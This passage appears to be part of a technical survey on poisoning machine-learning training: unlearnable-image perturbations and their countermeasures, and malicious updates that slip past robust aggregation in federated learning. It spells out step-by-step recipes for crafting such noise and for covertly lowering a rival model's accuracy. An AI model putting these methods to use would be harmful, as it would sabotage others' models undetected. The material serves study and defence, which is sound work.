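A case at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, shows that companies do worry about insiders. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024) reports that ByteDance confirmed the dismissal but called rumours of losses in the tens of millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated" and said its large models were unaffected. According to the South China Morning Post, an internal notice accused the intern of tampering with code to disrupt a research project's training, which the intern repeatedly denied. ByteDance then sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about US$1.1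 million, according to *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (The Star, 2024). These accusations don't specify a change to the data order or the starting weights.

Reshuffling the data and drawing new starting weights are remedies only if the attacker doesn't control the code that does it. Shuffling the stored files doesn't help if malicious code sorts the data afterwards, and a compromised library will rearrange the new weights too. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show where the randomness in their batches came from.

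Rearranged weights are also easy to detect by counting the negative weights in each unit. In a layer with 784 inputs and ordinary random weights, the share of a unit's weights that are negative is rarely more than four or five percentage points from 50%. In the crossed arrangement, many units have almost only negative weights. An engineer who fine-tunes somebody else's model can't use this test, because training has already changed the weights, and can't draw new random weights without losing what the model has learned.

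Shuffling the data and starting from independent random weights did not stop the synthetic-image attacks in *Let the Neurons Die*. The victim did both, and most of the single-digit attacks still lowered accuracy by eight to ten points after five epochs. The researchers suggest screening the data for poison and monitoring how often units are active, but they tested neither defence.

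## Unlearnable images: training data that teach a network the wrong feature

People who post photographs online have no access to the code that may later train on them, but they can alter each photograph before posting it. They can make changes too small for anyone to see, hoping that a network trained on the altered photographs will do badly on ordinary ones. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) named such images in *Unlearnable Examples*. They wanted to help people stop companies from training commercial models on personal images without consent.

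Despite this protective aim, the technique is an availability attack, because the owner changes training data to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. It is also a clean-label attack, since every label stays correct. Papers often call the owner the defender and the company that trains on the images the attacker, which reverses the usual roles, so "owner" and "trainer" are clearer terms.

The owner alters nearly every image but usually changes each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. These limits are almost the opposite of those for attacks that add bad examples.

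### How invisible noise can outweigh a picture

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values. Suppose the owner draws a random pattern of 3,072 plus and minus signs for the class "cat", then changes each value in every cat image by 8/255 of the full range, raising it where the sign is plus and lowering it where the sign is minus. A simple detector for this pattern multiplies each colour value, measured from mid-grey, by the pattern's sign at that position and adds up the results.

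The noise contributes 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96, because all its terms have the same sign. The picture's terms have mixed signs and mostly cancel. If its values typically lie 0.25 from mid-grey, their sum is usually around 0.25 × √3,072, or 14, positive or negative. The detector therefore finds the pattern easily, although no value has moved by more than about 3% of the range.

Such a pattern is a shortcut that lets a network fit every training label while learning little about cats. Clean test images don't contain the pattern, so the network has almost no basis for classifying them.

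However, when Huang and colleagues gave each class its own random noise, the network still learned some real features in the early epochs, and its accuracy on clean images collapsed only later. A trainer who stopped at about epoch 15 would have kept a useful model.

### Noise that minimises the training error

Huang and colleagues wanted noise that would work from the first epoch. They made it by solving

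min over w of (1/n) Σ min over δ_i of loss(f_w(x_i + δ_i), y_i)

Here δ_i is the noise added to image x_i, and each of its entries must lie between −8/255 and 8/255. This is a min-min problem because the noise and the weights both minimise the same training loss. The formula contains no test images. In the bilevel problem for added examples, the attacker raised the validation loss while the victim lowered the training loss.

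The reasoning is that if the noise already accounts for the label, the loss is almost zero, so the gradient stays small and the weights hardly move towards features of the picture. The formula does not include test accuracy, which falls as a side effect.

Huang and colleagues solved the problem by alternating between the two minimisations. For CIFAR-10, with separate noise for each image, the procedure was:

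1. Train a ResNet-18 for 10 steps on the images with their current noise.
2. Hold the network fixed and adjust the noise on every image in 20 small steps, each of which moves every colour value by 0.8/255 in the direction that lowers the loss.
3. After each step, clip any change that exceeds 8/255.
4. Repeat until the network misclassifies fewer than 1% of the altered images.

A single step of the noise update is

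x′ ← clip(x′ − α · sign(∇_x loss(f(x′), y)))

This resembles gradient descent on the weights, except that it changes the image while the weights stay fixed. The network trains for only a few steps between updates to the noise. If it trained fully on the images first, its loss would already be low, and the noise could reduce it only slightly.

Sample-wise noise is made separately for each image. Class-wise noise uses one pattern for all the images in a class, so CIFAR-10 needs 10 patterns instead of 50,000. Making class-wise noise takes about 10% of the time of a normal training run, compared with 60% for sample-wise noise, and an owner can add a finished pattern to new pictures without further computing. But a pattern that recurs across a whole class is easier to expose, and different owners whose pictures belong to the same class would have to agree on it. The need for agreement may be only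 a mild problem, because test accuracy rose only from 16.42% to 25.41% when each image received one of two independently made patterns for its class.

With sample-wise noise on every training image, the test accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.77% to 19.93%. Class-wise noise lowered it from 94.95% to 16.42%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from about 71% to 14.81% with sample-wise noise and 3.95% with class-wise noise. Noise made with ResNet-18 also lowered the accuracy of other networks, though VGG-11, an older design, still reached 29.00% on CIFAR-10 with sample-wise noise. These results are from 2021 and apply to training without special precautions.

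Huang and colleagues also tried a more realistic case, altering the training photographs of 50 of the 10,575 people in a face-recognition dataset. They made the noise using photographs of 100 other people, so the photographs' owners needed no access to the trainer's data. The trained system recognised the 50 people in 16% of their unaltered photographs, compared with 86% for everyone else.

### Noise that maximises the error

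Fowl and colleagues, whose altered images left ResNet-18 with 6.25% accuracy on clean data, went in the opposite direction. Error-maximising noise makes an image harder for a network to classify correctly. The general problem is

max over δ of min over w of Σ loss(f_w(x_i + δ_i), y_i)

Fowl and colleagues simplified the method by using a fixed, already trained network. They adjusted each image until this network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then released the image with its true label.

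Suppose the wrong class for dogs is "cat". Every dog image then contains fine detail that a trained network classifies as a cat, and a new network learns to associate this detail with the label "dog". Real cat photographs contain similar detail, so the new network tends to label them as dogs. This would explain why accuracy fell below the 10% expected from guessing.

Huang and colleagues had also tested error-maximising noise and found that it did little harm when made separately for each image. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, attribute the difference to the number of adjustment steps per image, saying that 20 are too few and 250 are enough.

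The two kinds of noise appear to leave a network in different states. Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, measured how sensitive the training loss is to each layer's weights:

S(w_l) = max over ‖v‖ ≤ ε of |L(w_l + v) − L(w_l)|

Here w_l denotes the weights of layer l, and v is a small change to them. Ye and colleagues count parameters as learnable when this sensitivity exceeds a threshold set using a clean training run. Their "unlearnable distance" is the average number of learnable parameters when training on altered data, divided by the number when training on clean data.

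On CIFAR-10 the ratio was 0.187 for error-minimising noise and 1.639 for Fowl and colleagues' error-maximising noise, although test accuracy was similar, at 26.52% and 29.85%. With error-minimising noise, most of the network soon stopped changing in ways that affected the loss, while with error-maximising noise it kept learning the wrong things. Ye and colleagues conclude that error-maximising images are not truly unlearnable.

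However, the ratio is a poor measure of how much protection an owner gets. On a subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it was above 1 for five of the six kinds of noise tested, yet test accuracy was 5% or lower for all six.

### Is the shortcut a linear one?

Huang and colleagues thought that their two forms of noise worked differently. Class-wise noise predicts the label, but they saw no explicit link between the label and sample-wise noise. Yu and colleagues (2022) offered one explanation for both. According to Ye and colleagues, Yu's group found that the noise in every unlearnable dataset it considered made the classes almost perfectly linearly separable, meaning a linear classifier could tell them apart from the noise alone. Noise computed image by image therefore still marks the class. Yu and colleagues also generated linearly separable noise directly, without training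 a network to guide it.

Liu and colleagues tested the shortcut account by moving the noise between images. If noise from a frog image is added to a clean picture of a ship, a network that has learned the noise rather than what ships look like should answer "frog". With their own noise, the network's answer matched the noise for 96.36% of clean test pictures. With robust error-minimising noise, a later variant of the 2021 method, the figure was about 18%. Robust error-minimising noise may work only together with the picture it was made for.

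A network trained on images with noise from the 2021 method classified only 23.87% of those same images correctly once the noise was removed, about the same as its accuracy on clean test images. Nearly all the error therefore comes from the difference between the altered and clean versions of an image, as in the table row for overfitting to altered content.

The shortcut can be nonlinear. Autoregressive noise, in which each value depends on its neighbours, cut test accuracy to 17.57% in Liu and colleagues' experiments, and the network's answers followed the transplanted noise 99.52% of the time. *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (Dang, Sura and Xiong, 2026) reports that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023) found this noise is not linearly separable. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across an image, so it can pick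 up a local rule that a linear classifier on raw pixels would miss.

Linear separability is still enough to make a strong poison, even if it isn't necessary. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues published a method called PIL that uses only a linear classifier. They first train the classifier on clean images, and then choose the noise δ for each image by minimising

0.9 × loss(f(δ), y) + 0.1 × KL(f(x − δ), uniform)

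The first term makes the noise alone predict the label. The second pushes the classifier's output on the altered image towards equal probabilities for every class, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The owner subtracts the finished noise from the image, so the trainer's network learns to recognise the negative of the noise.

PIL took 41 seconds for CIFAR-10, compared with about 27 minutes for the 2021 method and 15 hours for robust error-minimising noise. It left five different networks with accuracies between 12.77% and 20.32%. *UTOPIA* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on protecting tables of financial and medical records, proves a related result for linear classifiers. If the shortcut and the real features lie in perpendicular directions and the shortcut is κ times as strong, the weights on the real features shrink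 at least as fast as 1/κ.

Liu and colleagues go further and argue that unlearnable data work by making deep networks behave more like linear ones. To check this, they moved each test image one small step in the direction that raises the loss, reasoning that a single step does the most harm when a network is nearly linear. A step of 1/255 lowered accuracy by 44.4 points after training on a set in which PIL had altered half the images, compared with 28.0 points after training on clean images alone.

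All eight kinds of noise tested made networks more fragile in this way. But autoregressive noise, a non-linear shortcut, caused one of the largest extra drops, about 25 points compared with 16 for PIL. Either learning this shortcut makes a network more linear, or the test measures some other kind of fragility. The evidence is much stronger for shortcuts than for linearisation.

### Why altering most of the data is not enough

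The damage almost disappears if a modest share of the images stays clean. Huang and colleagues added sample-wise noise to randomly chosen parts of the CIFAR-10 training set and also trained networks on the clean part alone.

| Share of images altered | Test accuracy, altered and clean images together | Test accuracy, clean images alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.95% | 94.95% |
| 20% | 94.38% | 93.75% |
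| 40% | 93.10% | 92.56% |
| 60% | 91.90% | 89.77% |
| 80% | 86.85% | 84.30% |
| 100% | 19.93% | No clean images |

Altering 80% of the images lowered accuracy by only about 8 points, because the network still learned from the clean ones. The 40,000 altered images were nearly useless to the trainer, adding just 2.55 points to the accuracy achieved with the 10,000 clean images alone.

Liu and colleagues explain this with the gradients. Write α for the share of altered images, and L_c and L_u for the average losses on the clean and altered ones. For a small learning rate η, one step of gradient descent changes the clean loss by approximately

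−η ∇L_c · (α ∇L_u + (1 − α) ∇L_c)

In the experiments the two gradients were close to perpendicular, so ∇L_c · ∇L_u is about zero and the change in clean loss per step reduces to about −η(1 − α)‖∇L_c‖². With 80% of the images altered, the clean loss still falls at a fifth of the normal rate, and more training can make up for this.

Gradient canceling, by contrast, relies on added images whose gradients point against those of the clean data, but that attack did not have to keep its changes invisible.

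An owner who controls a whole class is better protected. When Huang and colleagues altered every bird image but no others, the network misclassified most clean birds but performed normally on the other nine classes. In face recognition each person is a class, so the 50 people could protect themselves without anyone else's help. The table suggests that the protection would be much weaker for someone whose unaltered photographs were already online.

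### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is a standard way of making networks harder to fool. At every step the trainer looks for the small change to each image that raises the loss most, and trains on the changed image:

min over w of (1/n) Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of loss(f_w(x_i + δ), y_i)

If the radius ρ is at least as large as the owner's noise, the changes available to the trainer include removing that noise exactly. The trainer uses whichever change gives the highest loss, so the loss can't be lower than on the clean image. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2022) uses this inequality to show that the owner's noise must be larger than the trainer's radius to give any protection.

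Huang and colleagues had already seen this weakness when adversarial training on their altered images gave about 85% accuracy, compared with 95% for ordinary training on clean images. Adversarial training itself causes much of the remaining loss. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training with a radius of 8/255 reached 80.59% accuracy on clean images and 79.25% on images altered by PIL, so the noise lowered accuracy by little more than a percentage point. Their adversarial training worked best with a radius of 4/255, reaching 83.36% on altered images.

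Fu and colleagues responded with robust error-minimising noise. The owner solves a min-min-max problem to find noise that keeps the loss low even after the trainer makes the change that raises it most. The first version failed when the trainer applied standard cropping and flipping, so they averaged the loss over many such transformations while making the noise. They report that the result resists adversarial training in a range of settings. But a trainer willing to give up some accuracy can increase the radius used in adversarial training, and the owner can't keep enlarging the noise in response without making it visible.

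### Compression and augmentation

A trainer can often remove a shortcut with less computation by processing the images first. Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of noise and treatments. In the table, "ordinary" means random crops and flips, JPEG compression is very heavy (quality 10), and mixup blends random pairs of images and their labels.

| Noise | Ordinary | Converted to grey | JPEG at quality 10 | Mixup |
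|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 91.45% | 88.84% | 83.90% | 93.87% |
| Error-minimising (2021) | 24.82% | 89.15% | 80.94% | 48.26% |
| Error-maximising (Fowl and colleagues) | 19.11% | 19.38% | 83.14% | 20.30% |
| Robust error-minimising (Fu and colleagues) | 23.24% | 69.35% | 82.79% | 24.91% |
| Linearly separable (Yu and colleagues) | 23.92% | 82.79% | 79.34% | 26.41% |
| Autoregressive | 17.57% | 38.38% | 83.35% | 15.87% |
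| PIL | 12.87% | 17.01% | 76.71% | 11.05% |

Converting the images to greyscale completely removed the effect of the 2021 noise. It had no effect on Fowl and colleagues' noise, but heavy JPEG compression restored accuracy to within a point of that for clean images compressed the same way. JPEG discards fine detail, where much of the noise lies. Heavy compression worked against every kind of noise in the table, though it also lowered accuracy on clean images by about 7.5 points. At quality 30, Yu and colleagues' noise was the most resistant, limiting accuracy to 40.20%, compared with 58.37% for PIL, but neither remained effective at quality 10.

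A trainer who has a small trusted set of clean images doesn't need to know which noise the owner used. The trainer can try each treatment and keep the one that gives the highest accuracy on that set.

Stronger augmentation avoids much of the damage to picture quality. UEraser, which Qin and colleagues published in 2023, makes several randomly transformed versions of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. A shortcut that survives a transformation keeps the loss low, so this method tends to select versions in which the transformation has broken the shortcut. In Dang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 trained with UEraser on six kinds of altered data reached between 83.88% and 90.21% accuracy, compared with 91.93% when trained on clean data. UEraser needs long training, which took 200 epochs in these tests.

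In October 2026, Dang and colleagues tried to find the transformations automatically. Their method, GAA, works as follows:

1. Train a substitute network on the altered images until it relies on the shortcut.
2. Hold it fixed, and use gradient ascent to find combinations of up to 18 image operations, such as shearing and blurring, that raise its loss most. Penalties keep the pictures recognisable.
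3. Train the real model on images transformed in these ways, choosing the version with the highest loss during the first 50 epochs.

GAA restored accuracy to 80.0% against error-minimising noise, while a random search over the same operations reached 77.29%. The older UEraser reached 83.88%.

GAA also overfitted to the noise used in its search. On autoregressive noise, the same combinations gave an accuracy of only 22.10%, compared with 48.01% for random search and 89.36% for UEraser. Dang and colleagues suggest that the combinations carry over only to noise with a similar structure, and autoregressive noise, unlike error-minimising noise, isn't linearly separable. When they repeated the search on another kind of noise, accuracy rose from 54.95% with the original combinations to 85.88%.

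### Starting from a pretrained network

Most of these experiments train a network from random weights, but companies often start from one already trained on a large collection of other images. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) used unlearnable data to fine-tune a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. Such a network can already extract useful features from images, so it can connect them to the labels without relying on the noise.

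| Noise on CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy from random weights | Test accuracy from pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising (2021) | 16.42% | 61.82% |
| Robust error-minimising (2022) | 15.18% | 74.46% |
| Linearly separable (2022) | 13.54% | 54.20% |
| Transferable unlearnable examples (2023) | 10.67% | 82.72% |
| BAIT (2026) | 10.18% | 14.40% |

The 2023 method offered almost no protection, because the pretrained network's test accuracy was 84.10% when trained on clean images and nearly the same when trained on altered ones. When Li and colleagues replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time, test accuracy after training on altered images fell steadily. This supports the view that pretraining overcame the noise.

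They designed BAIT, the method in the last row, to overcome it. BAIT gives each class its own pattern and alternates between two tasks. In the first, a pretrained network trains on pictures with their own class's pattern and the correct label, as a real trainer's network would. In the second, BAIT puts one class's pattern on another class's picture and adjusts the pattern until the network classifies the picture by the pattern. For example, the network should classify a frog with the ship pattern as a ship.

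The 2021 method's noise only has to support the right answer, which a pretrained network can often get from the picture anyway. BAIT's patterns have to override the picture and lead the network to a wrong class. The target is first the wrong class that the network scores as most likely for each image, then a random wrong class, and finally the least likely one. Simply remaking the 2021 noise with a pretrained network helped the attack very little, since test accuracy was still 59.84%.

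BAIT also withstood most image processing. Mixup raised accuracy to 21.08%, and JPEG compression at quality 20 raised it to 27.48%. Compression at quality 10 raised it to 68.08%, close to the 73.95% from clean images compressed the same way.

A pretrained ResNet-18 should score higher than 84.10% on clean CIFAR-10, so the trainer in these experiments was not strong. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, got about 95% on clean images while keeping the weights of one early block fixed, or "frozen", during fine-tuning. They found that freezing the first two of the network's four blocks was especially effective against unlearnable data. Accuracy rose to 64.93% with the 2021 noise and 79.27% with autoregressive noise, compared with 18.47% and 13.91% when training started from random weights. Freezing the last two blocks instead left autoregressive noise almost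 as harmful as before.

Early layers trained on natural photographs respond mainly to broad shapes and smooth changes, whereas the noise consists mostly of finer detail. Wang and colleagues found that the frozen layers produced nearly the same output for an image with and without noise, so little of the shortcut reached the layers that were still learning. Li and colleagues fine-tuned all the layers, so their results don't show how well BAIT would work against frozen early layers.

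### Where the contest stands

In *SoK* (May 2026), Zhang, Xia and colleagues systematically reviewed 187 works on unlearnable data and on removing knowledge from trained models, and concluded that current methods do not reliably prevent unauthorised learning. They tested six kinds of noise on three networks and found that the results depended heavily on the setting. One kind reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10.02%, but ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer (a newer type of network), still reached about 75%, close to its 77.57% on clean images.

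Some of the noise also worked less well on larger images. In the review's test on 100 ImageNet classes, ResNet-18 reached 63.42% accuracy when trained on clean images and 47.26% when trained on images with class-wise noise from Huang and colleagues' 2021 method. Huang and colleagues had reported 2.70% on a different set of 100 classes, with noise of up to 16/255. Fowl and colleagues' noise still worked well in the review's test, holding ResNet-18 to 6.38%.

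Zhang and colleagues also searched for small changes to the weights of networks trained on altered data that would restore their accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, such changes recovered much of the lost accuracy for all six kinds of noise. A network can therefore score badly on clean images even when its weights are close to ones that do well.

An altered image that is useless for one task can still be useful for another. Ye and colleagues trained networks on Taskonomy, a dataset that supports several tasks at once, and found that altered images still worked well for semantic segmentation, which means dividing a picture into meaningful regions. This is probably because the noise acts as a substitute for a class label, which doesn't show where one region ends and another begins.

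Huang and colleagues found a similar limit with faces. They altered the photographs of 50 people, which made those people hard to recognise by name. But a system that only checked whether two photographs showed the same person still worked fairly well on them, because it could learn to compare faces from the unaltered photographs of the other 10,525 people. Its performance fell almost to chance only when the researchers altered everybody's photographs.

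Liu and colleagues accept that trainers will always find some way to learn from pictures that people can still understand. In their view, an owner succeeds by making this difficult, since PIL takes less than a minute to apply, while adversarial training is slow and reduces accuracy. That argument is weaker against easy measures such as compression or a pretrained network, which many trainers would use anyway. Timing also favours the trainer. An owner has to choose the noise before releasing a photograph and can't change the copies that others have already collected, while a trainer can keep those copies and try again when a better countermeasure appears. Artists who use tools such as Nightshade against image generators face the same difficulty.

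## Malicious updates in federated learning

A malicious participant in federated learning is directly involved in training, unlike someone who posts altered photographs. Sending false updates is model poisoning in the narrow sense.

Federated learning trains one shared model on data that stay with their owners. Google uses it for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, and WeBank uses it to assess credit risk. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, describe each round of training as three steps:

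1. A central server sends the current parameters to all participants, or to a random selection of them.
2. Each participant trains the model briefly on her own data and sends back the result.
3. The server combines the results into a new shared model.

In the simplest version the server takes an average:

w ← w + (1/n) Σ u_i

Here u_i is participant i's update, the parameters she ends with minus those she received, and n is the number of participants in the round. The server receives only the updates, so it can't check the data for wrong labels or strange images.

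### Two attackers among ten

Suppose a model has a single parameter and ten participants. Eight are honest, and their updates are 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, with a mean of 1.0. If the other two each send −10, the mean of all ten falls to −1.2 and the parameter moves the wrong way. Even one attacker could move the mean to any value by sending a large enough number.

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of a few participants. Three such rules date from 2017 and 2018:

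- The trimmed mean sorts the values for each parameter, drops a fixed number at each end, and averages the rest.
- The median takes the middle value for each parameter, or the mean of the middle two.
- Krum picks one participant's whole update and discards all the others. It chooses the update with the smallest score, which is the sum of squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where f is the largest number of attackers the server expects.

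The attackers may also choose a less conspicuous value than −10. Suppose both send 0.8, which an honest participant also sent. The table gives the combined update when the trimmed mean drops the two highest and two lowest values and Krum is set to allow for two attackers.

| Rule | Both attackers send −10 | Both attackers send 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.20 | 0.96 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.95 | 0.95 |
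| Median | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Krum | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The trimmed mean removes both −10s, but it also removes 1.1 and 1.2 from the other end, so the result is slightly low. If the attackers send 0.8 instead, the trimmed mean gives the same result, and no value looks out of place. Krum handles the −10s perfectly but does worst of all the methods against the 0.8s, because they give the honest 0.9s more close neighbours. The plain mean comes nearest to the truth against the 0.8s but is useless against the −10s.

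While the parameter is far from its best value, a combined update of 0.95 instead of 1.0 only slows learning, so that 100 rounds move the parameter by 95 instead of 100. The bias matters more near the end of training. Suppose the parameter has reached its best value, so that the honest updates average zero but still range from −0.2 to 0.2. If both attackers send −0.2, the trimmed mean is −0.05, and the parameter drifts until the honest updates average 0.05 and cancel the bias. Training then stalls at a point that the honest data would have corrected. The more the honest updates disagree, the further this point can be from the best value. A real network also has thousands or millions of parameters that an attacker can bias at once.

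### Attacks built to pass the robust rules

The robust rules came with mathematical guarantees, but these have conditions. Krum's guarantee requires that attackers make up somewhat less than half of the participants, and it covers only certain loss functions. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that small changes can do harm, whereas the designers of these rules had assumed that only large ones could. The paper studied distributed training, in which many machines (called workers) divide one dataset among themselves, so honest updates differ only by chance.

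Their attacker estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each parameter from the workers she controls, and has all of them report

μ + zσ

The attacker wants to move her values as many standard deviations (z) from the mean as she can while keeping them near the middle of all the workers' values. If she controls 24 of 50 workers, she needs two honest workers whose values lie beyond hers to make a majority of 26. In a normal distribution, about 4% of values lie more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and 4% of 50 is two, so she sets z to 1.75.

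Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on a small CIFAR-10 network that normally reached 59.6% accuracy. With 20% of the workers corrupt and a shift of one standard deviation, accuracy fell by 28% of its original value under plain averaging, 45% under the trimmed mean, 52% under Bulyan, which selects updates with Krum and then trims them, and 66% under Krum alone. The order matches the example with ten participants. Averaging did best because it diluted the corrupt values with all the honest ones. A server still can't rely on averaging, because the attacker can have one worker send an enormous update while the rest attack the robust rules.

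These losses may overstate what the attack can do with so few workers. By the same calculation, ten corrupt workers out of 51 should shift their values by about half a standard deviation, but the experiment used twice that. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, kept to the calculated shift and found that the attack barely affected accuracy on CIFAR-10, which averaged 70.1% across 17 defences and plain averaging, compared with 71.2% without an attack. They suggest that an attacker would have to tune z by hand.

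Fang and colleagues designed their attack for federated learning and adapted it to each aggregation rule. The attacker works out whether each parameter would rise or fall in the current round and pushes it the other way. Against the trimmed mean or the median, if a parameter would rise, all her devices send values just below the smallest honest one. Any lower value would do the same damage, as −10 and 0.8 do in the example, but values close to the honest range are harder to detect.

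Against Krum, the attacker has to get one of her own updates chosen. She starts from the model the server sent out, moves every parameter the wrong way by the same amount λ, and searches for the largest λ at which Krum still selects her update. Her other devices send near-copies, which give that update the close neighbours it needs to be selected.

In the experiments, the attacker controlled 20 of 100 devices. She saw only the data and models on those 20 in the harder version of the attack, and on all 100 devices in the easier one. The table gives a neural network's error rates on test images, averaged over 50 runs.

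| Data and rule | No attack | Attacker sees her own devices | Attacker sees all devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Krum | 11% | 75% | 77% |
| MNIST, trimmed mean | 6% | 14% | 23% |
| MNIST, median | 6% | 28% | 32% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Krum | 16% | 90% | 91% |
| Fashion-MNIST, trimmed mean | 10% | 26% | 28% |
| Fashion-MNIST, median | 9% | 21% | 29% |

Krum did worst because it uses only one participant's update at each step, so an attacker whose update is selected controls the whole step. Discarding the other updates also raises its error when nobody attacks, to 11% on MNIST compared with 4% for plain averaging.

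Fang and colleagues found that the attack became effective once the attacker controlled more than about 10–15% of the devices. It also did more harm when participants held different kinds of data, because their honest updates then varied more and left more room for false ones.

They also tried poisoning the data on the compromised devices instead. Back-gradient descent took ten days to produce 240 poisoned examples for a training set of 6,000 digits. These raised the error under the trimmed mean from 12% to 13%, while false updates raised it to 27%. An attacker who writes the update directly can send values that no set of training examples could produce.

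### Choosing how much damage to do

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control*, designed an attack that can lower a model's accuracy by a chosen amount. An attacker may prefer a small drop because a model that gets three-quarters of its answers wrong will not stay in use for long. In their example, a company wants a competitor's model to be slightly worse than its own without anyone suspecting sabotage.

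The attacker doesn't know the server's rule or see any honest updates, but like every participant she receives the shared model in each round. The attack works as follows:

1. From the past models, predict what the next one would be without an attack. The method is exponential smoothing, a standard way of extending a trend.
2. Retrain a copy of the predicted model until its accuracy, measured on the attacker's own data, falls to the chosen level.
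3. Send updates that will make the server's average equal to this worse model.

The third step is simple arithmetic if the server uses plain averaging. To move the average of n updates by d, each of m attackers must change her update by (n/m)d. In the example with ten participants, two attackers who want an average of 0.9 instead of 1.0 must each change their update by 5 × (−0.1), so they each send 0.5 instead of an honest 1.0.

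Zhang, Yao and colleagues made 20% of participants malicious and tried to lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.5%, 5% and 10% under each of nine aggregation rules. In 22 of the 27 combinations, the actual drop was within 1% of the target. Plain averaging was the easiest rule to control, with an average miss of at most 0.43%, but several robust rules were nearly as easy. The largest miss, 3.29%, was under DnC, which removes the updates furthest along the direction in which updates vary most.

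A second version of the attack does as much damage as possible while keeping the false updates no further from the predicted average than the attacker's own honest ones. It cut accuracy from 84.2% to about 36% under the trimmed mean, but only to about 76% under DnC. These results are for the case where every participant takes part in every round. All the attacks in the comparison were weaker when the server chose participants at random, because the attacker was then absent from some rounds.

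The controlled version would be hard to notice, because a developer rarely knows what accuracy a new model should reach. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about small losses of accuracy in general. A company whose model scores 80% cannot tell that it could have scored 85%.

### Underfitting or overfitting

Malicious updates leave the honest participants' data intact, so a damaged model's accuracy on those data would show whether it underfits or overfits.

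These attacks seem likely to cause underfitting because the false updates counteract the honest ones, which lower the loss on the honest data. When the two cancel, as in gradient canceling, the shared model stops changing even though the honest data could still improve it.

Direct evidence is scarce because the experiments reported test accuracy. Fang and colleagues mention that training error kept falling until convergence during their attack, so the network was still learning something, and a server monitoring training error for a sudden rise would not have detected one. They don't report the final training error. It was probably high in the worst cases, since a network that had fitted the honest digits would be unlikely to misclassify 75% of new ones.

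Some of the damage comes from instability late in training. For the attacker who saw only her own devices, the error with median aggregation fell from 28% to 11% when the server kept the version of the network with the lowest test error instead of the last one. With Krum, the error fell only from 75% to 69%, so the network was never good during training.

*On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) describes a clearer case of underfitting. Under local differential privacy, participants add random noise to what they send so that nobody can reconstruct their data. The attacker trains to raise the loss instead of lowering it, and keeps the result within the limits that the privacy scheme and the server's rule impose. The attack either kept training from converging or greatly reduced accuracy.

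### How many attackers are realistic

Most of these experiments give the attacker about a fifth of the participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues, who include researchers at Google, argue that this is far from what happens in practice. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones. To send false updates, the attacker has to break into each phone and keep control of it. At the paper's estimate of about $25 per phone, 250 million phones would cost over $6 billion, excluding software development. Someone with that much access could make more money from bank fraud or ransomware.

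They consider 0.01% a realistic upper limit for participants who send false updates, which would be 100,000 phones in Gboard's case. They allow 0.1% for participants who only corrupt their own data, which takes less access. Large systems also choose only a few participants at random for each round. In one of their experiments, the server drew 50 of 34,000 participants, so an attacker who controlled 0.01% of them would take part in about one round in 200.

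The table gives their results for plain averaging, with no defence at all. Purchase is a dataset of shopping records with 100 classes.

| Data | No attack | 0.1% send updates from poisoned data | 0.01% send false updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper gives two different figures for the loss caused by false updates on a third dataset, of handwritten characters: ten percentage points in its introduction and about two in its detailed results.

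These figures make plain averaging look safer than it is, because they record the best accuracy the model reached in any round. The attacker can make her update as large as she likes, and Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that the model stops learning as soon as the server selects her. A server that tested each version and kept the best would get the accuracies in the table, but one that kept training without doing so would end up with a ruined model.

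Their case is stronger for servers with a simple defence. Norm-bounding multiplies any update u whose length ‖u‖ exceeds a limit τ by τ/‖u‖, then averages the updates as usual. It takes hardly more computation than plain averaging, while Krum has to compare every pair of updates. With realistic numbers of attackers, norm-bounding, the trimmed mean and a version of Krum that averages several updates all kept the loss of accuracy to one percentage point or less. When 0.1% of participants sent false updates for 5,000 rounds, accuracy fell by less than 5% under norm-bounding and was unaffected under the trimmed mean and the Krum variant.

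Shejwalkar and colleagues also consider false updates unlikely in federated learning among up to about 100 organisations, such as banks or hospitals, because the participants have contracts with one another and professionally maintained systems. An attacker would have to stay inside one of those systems throughout training.

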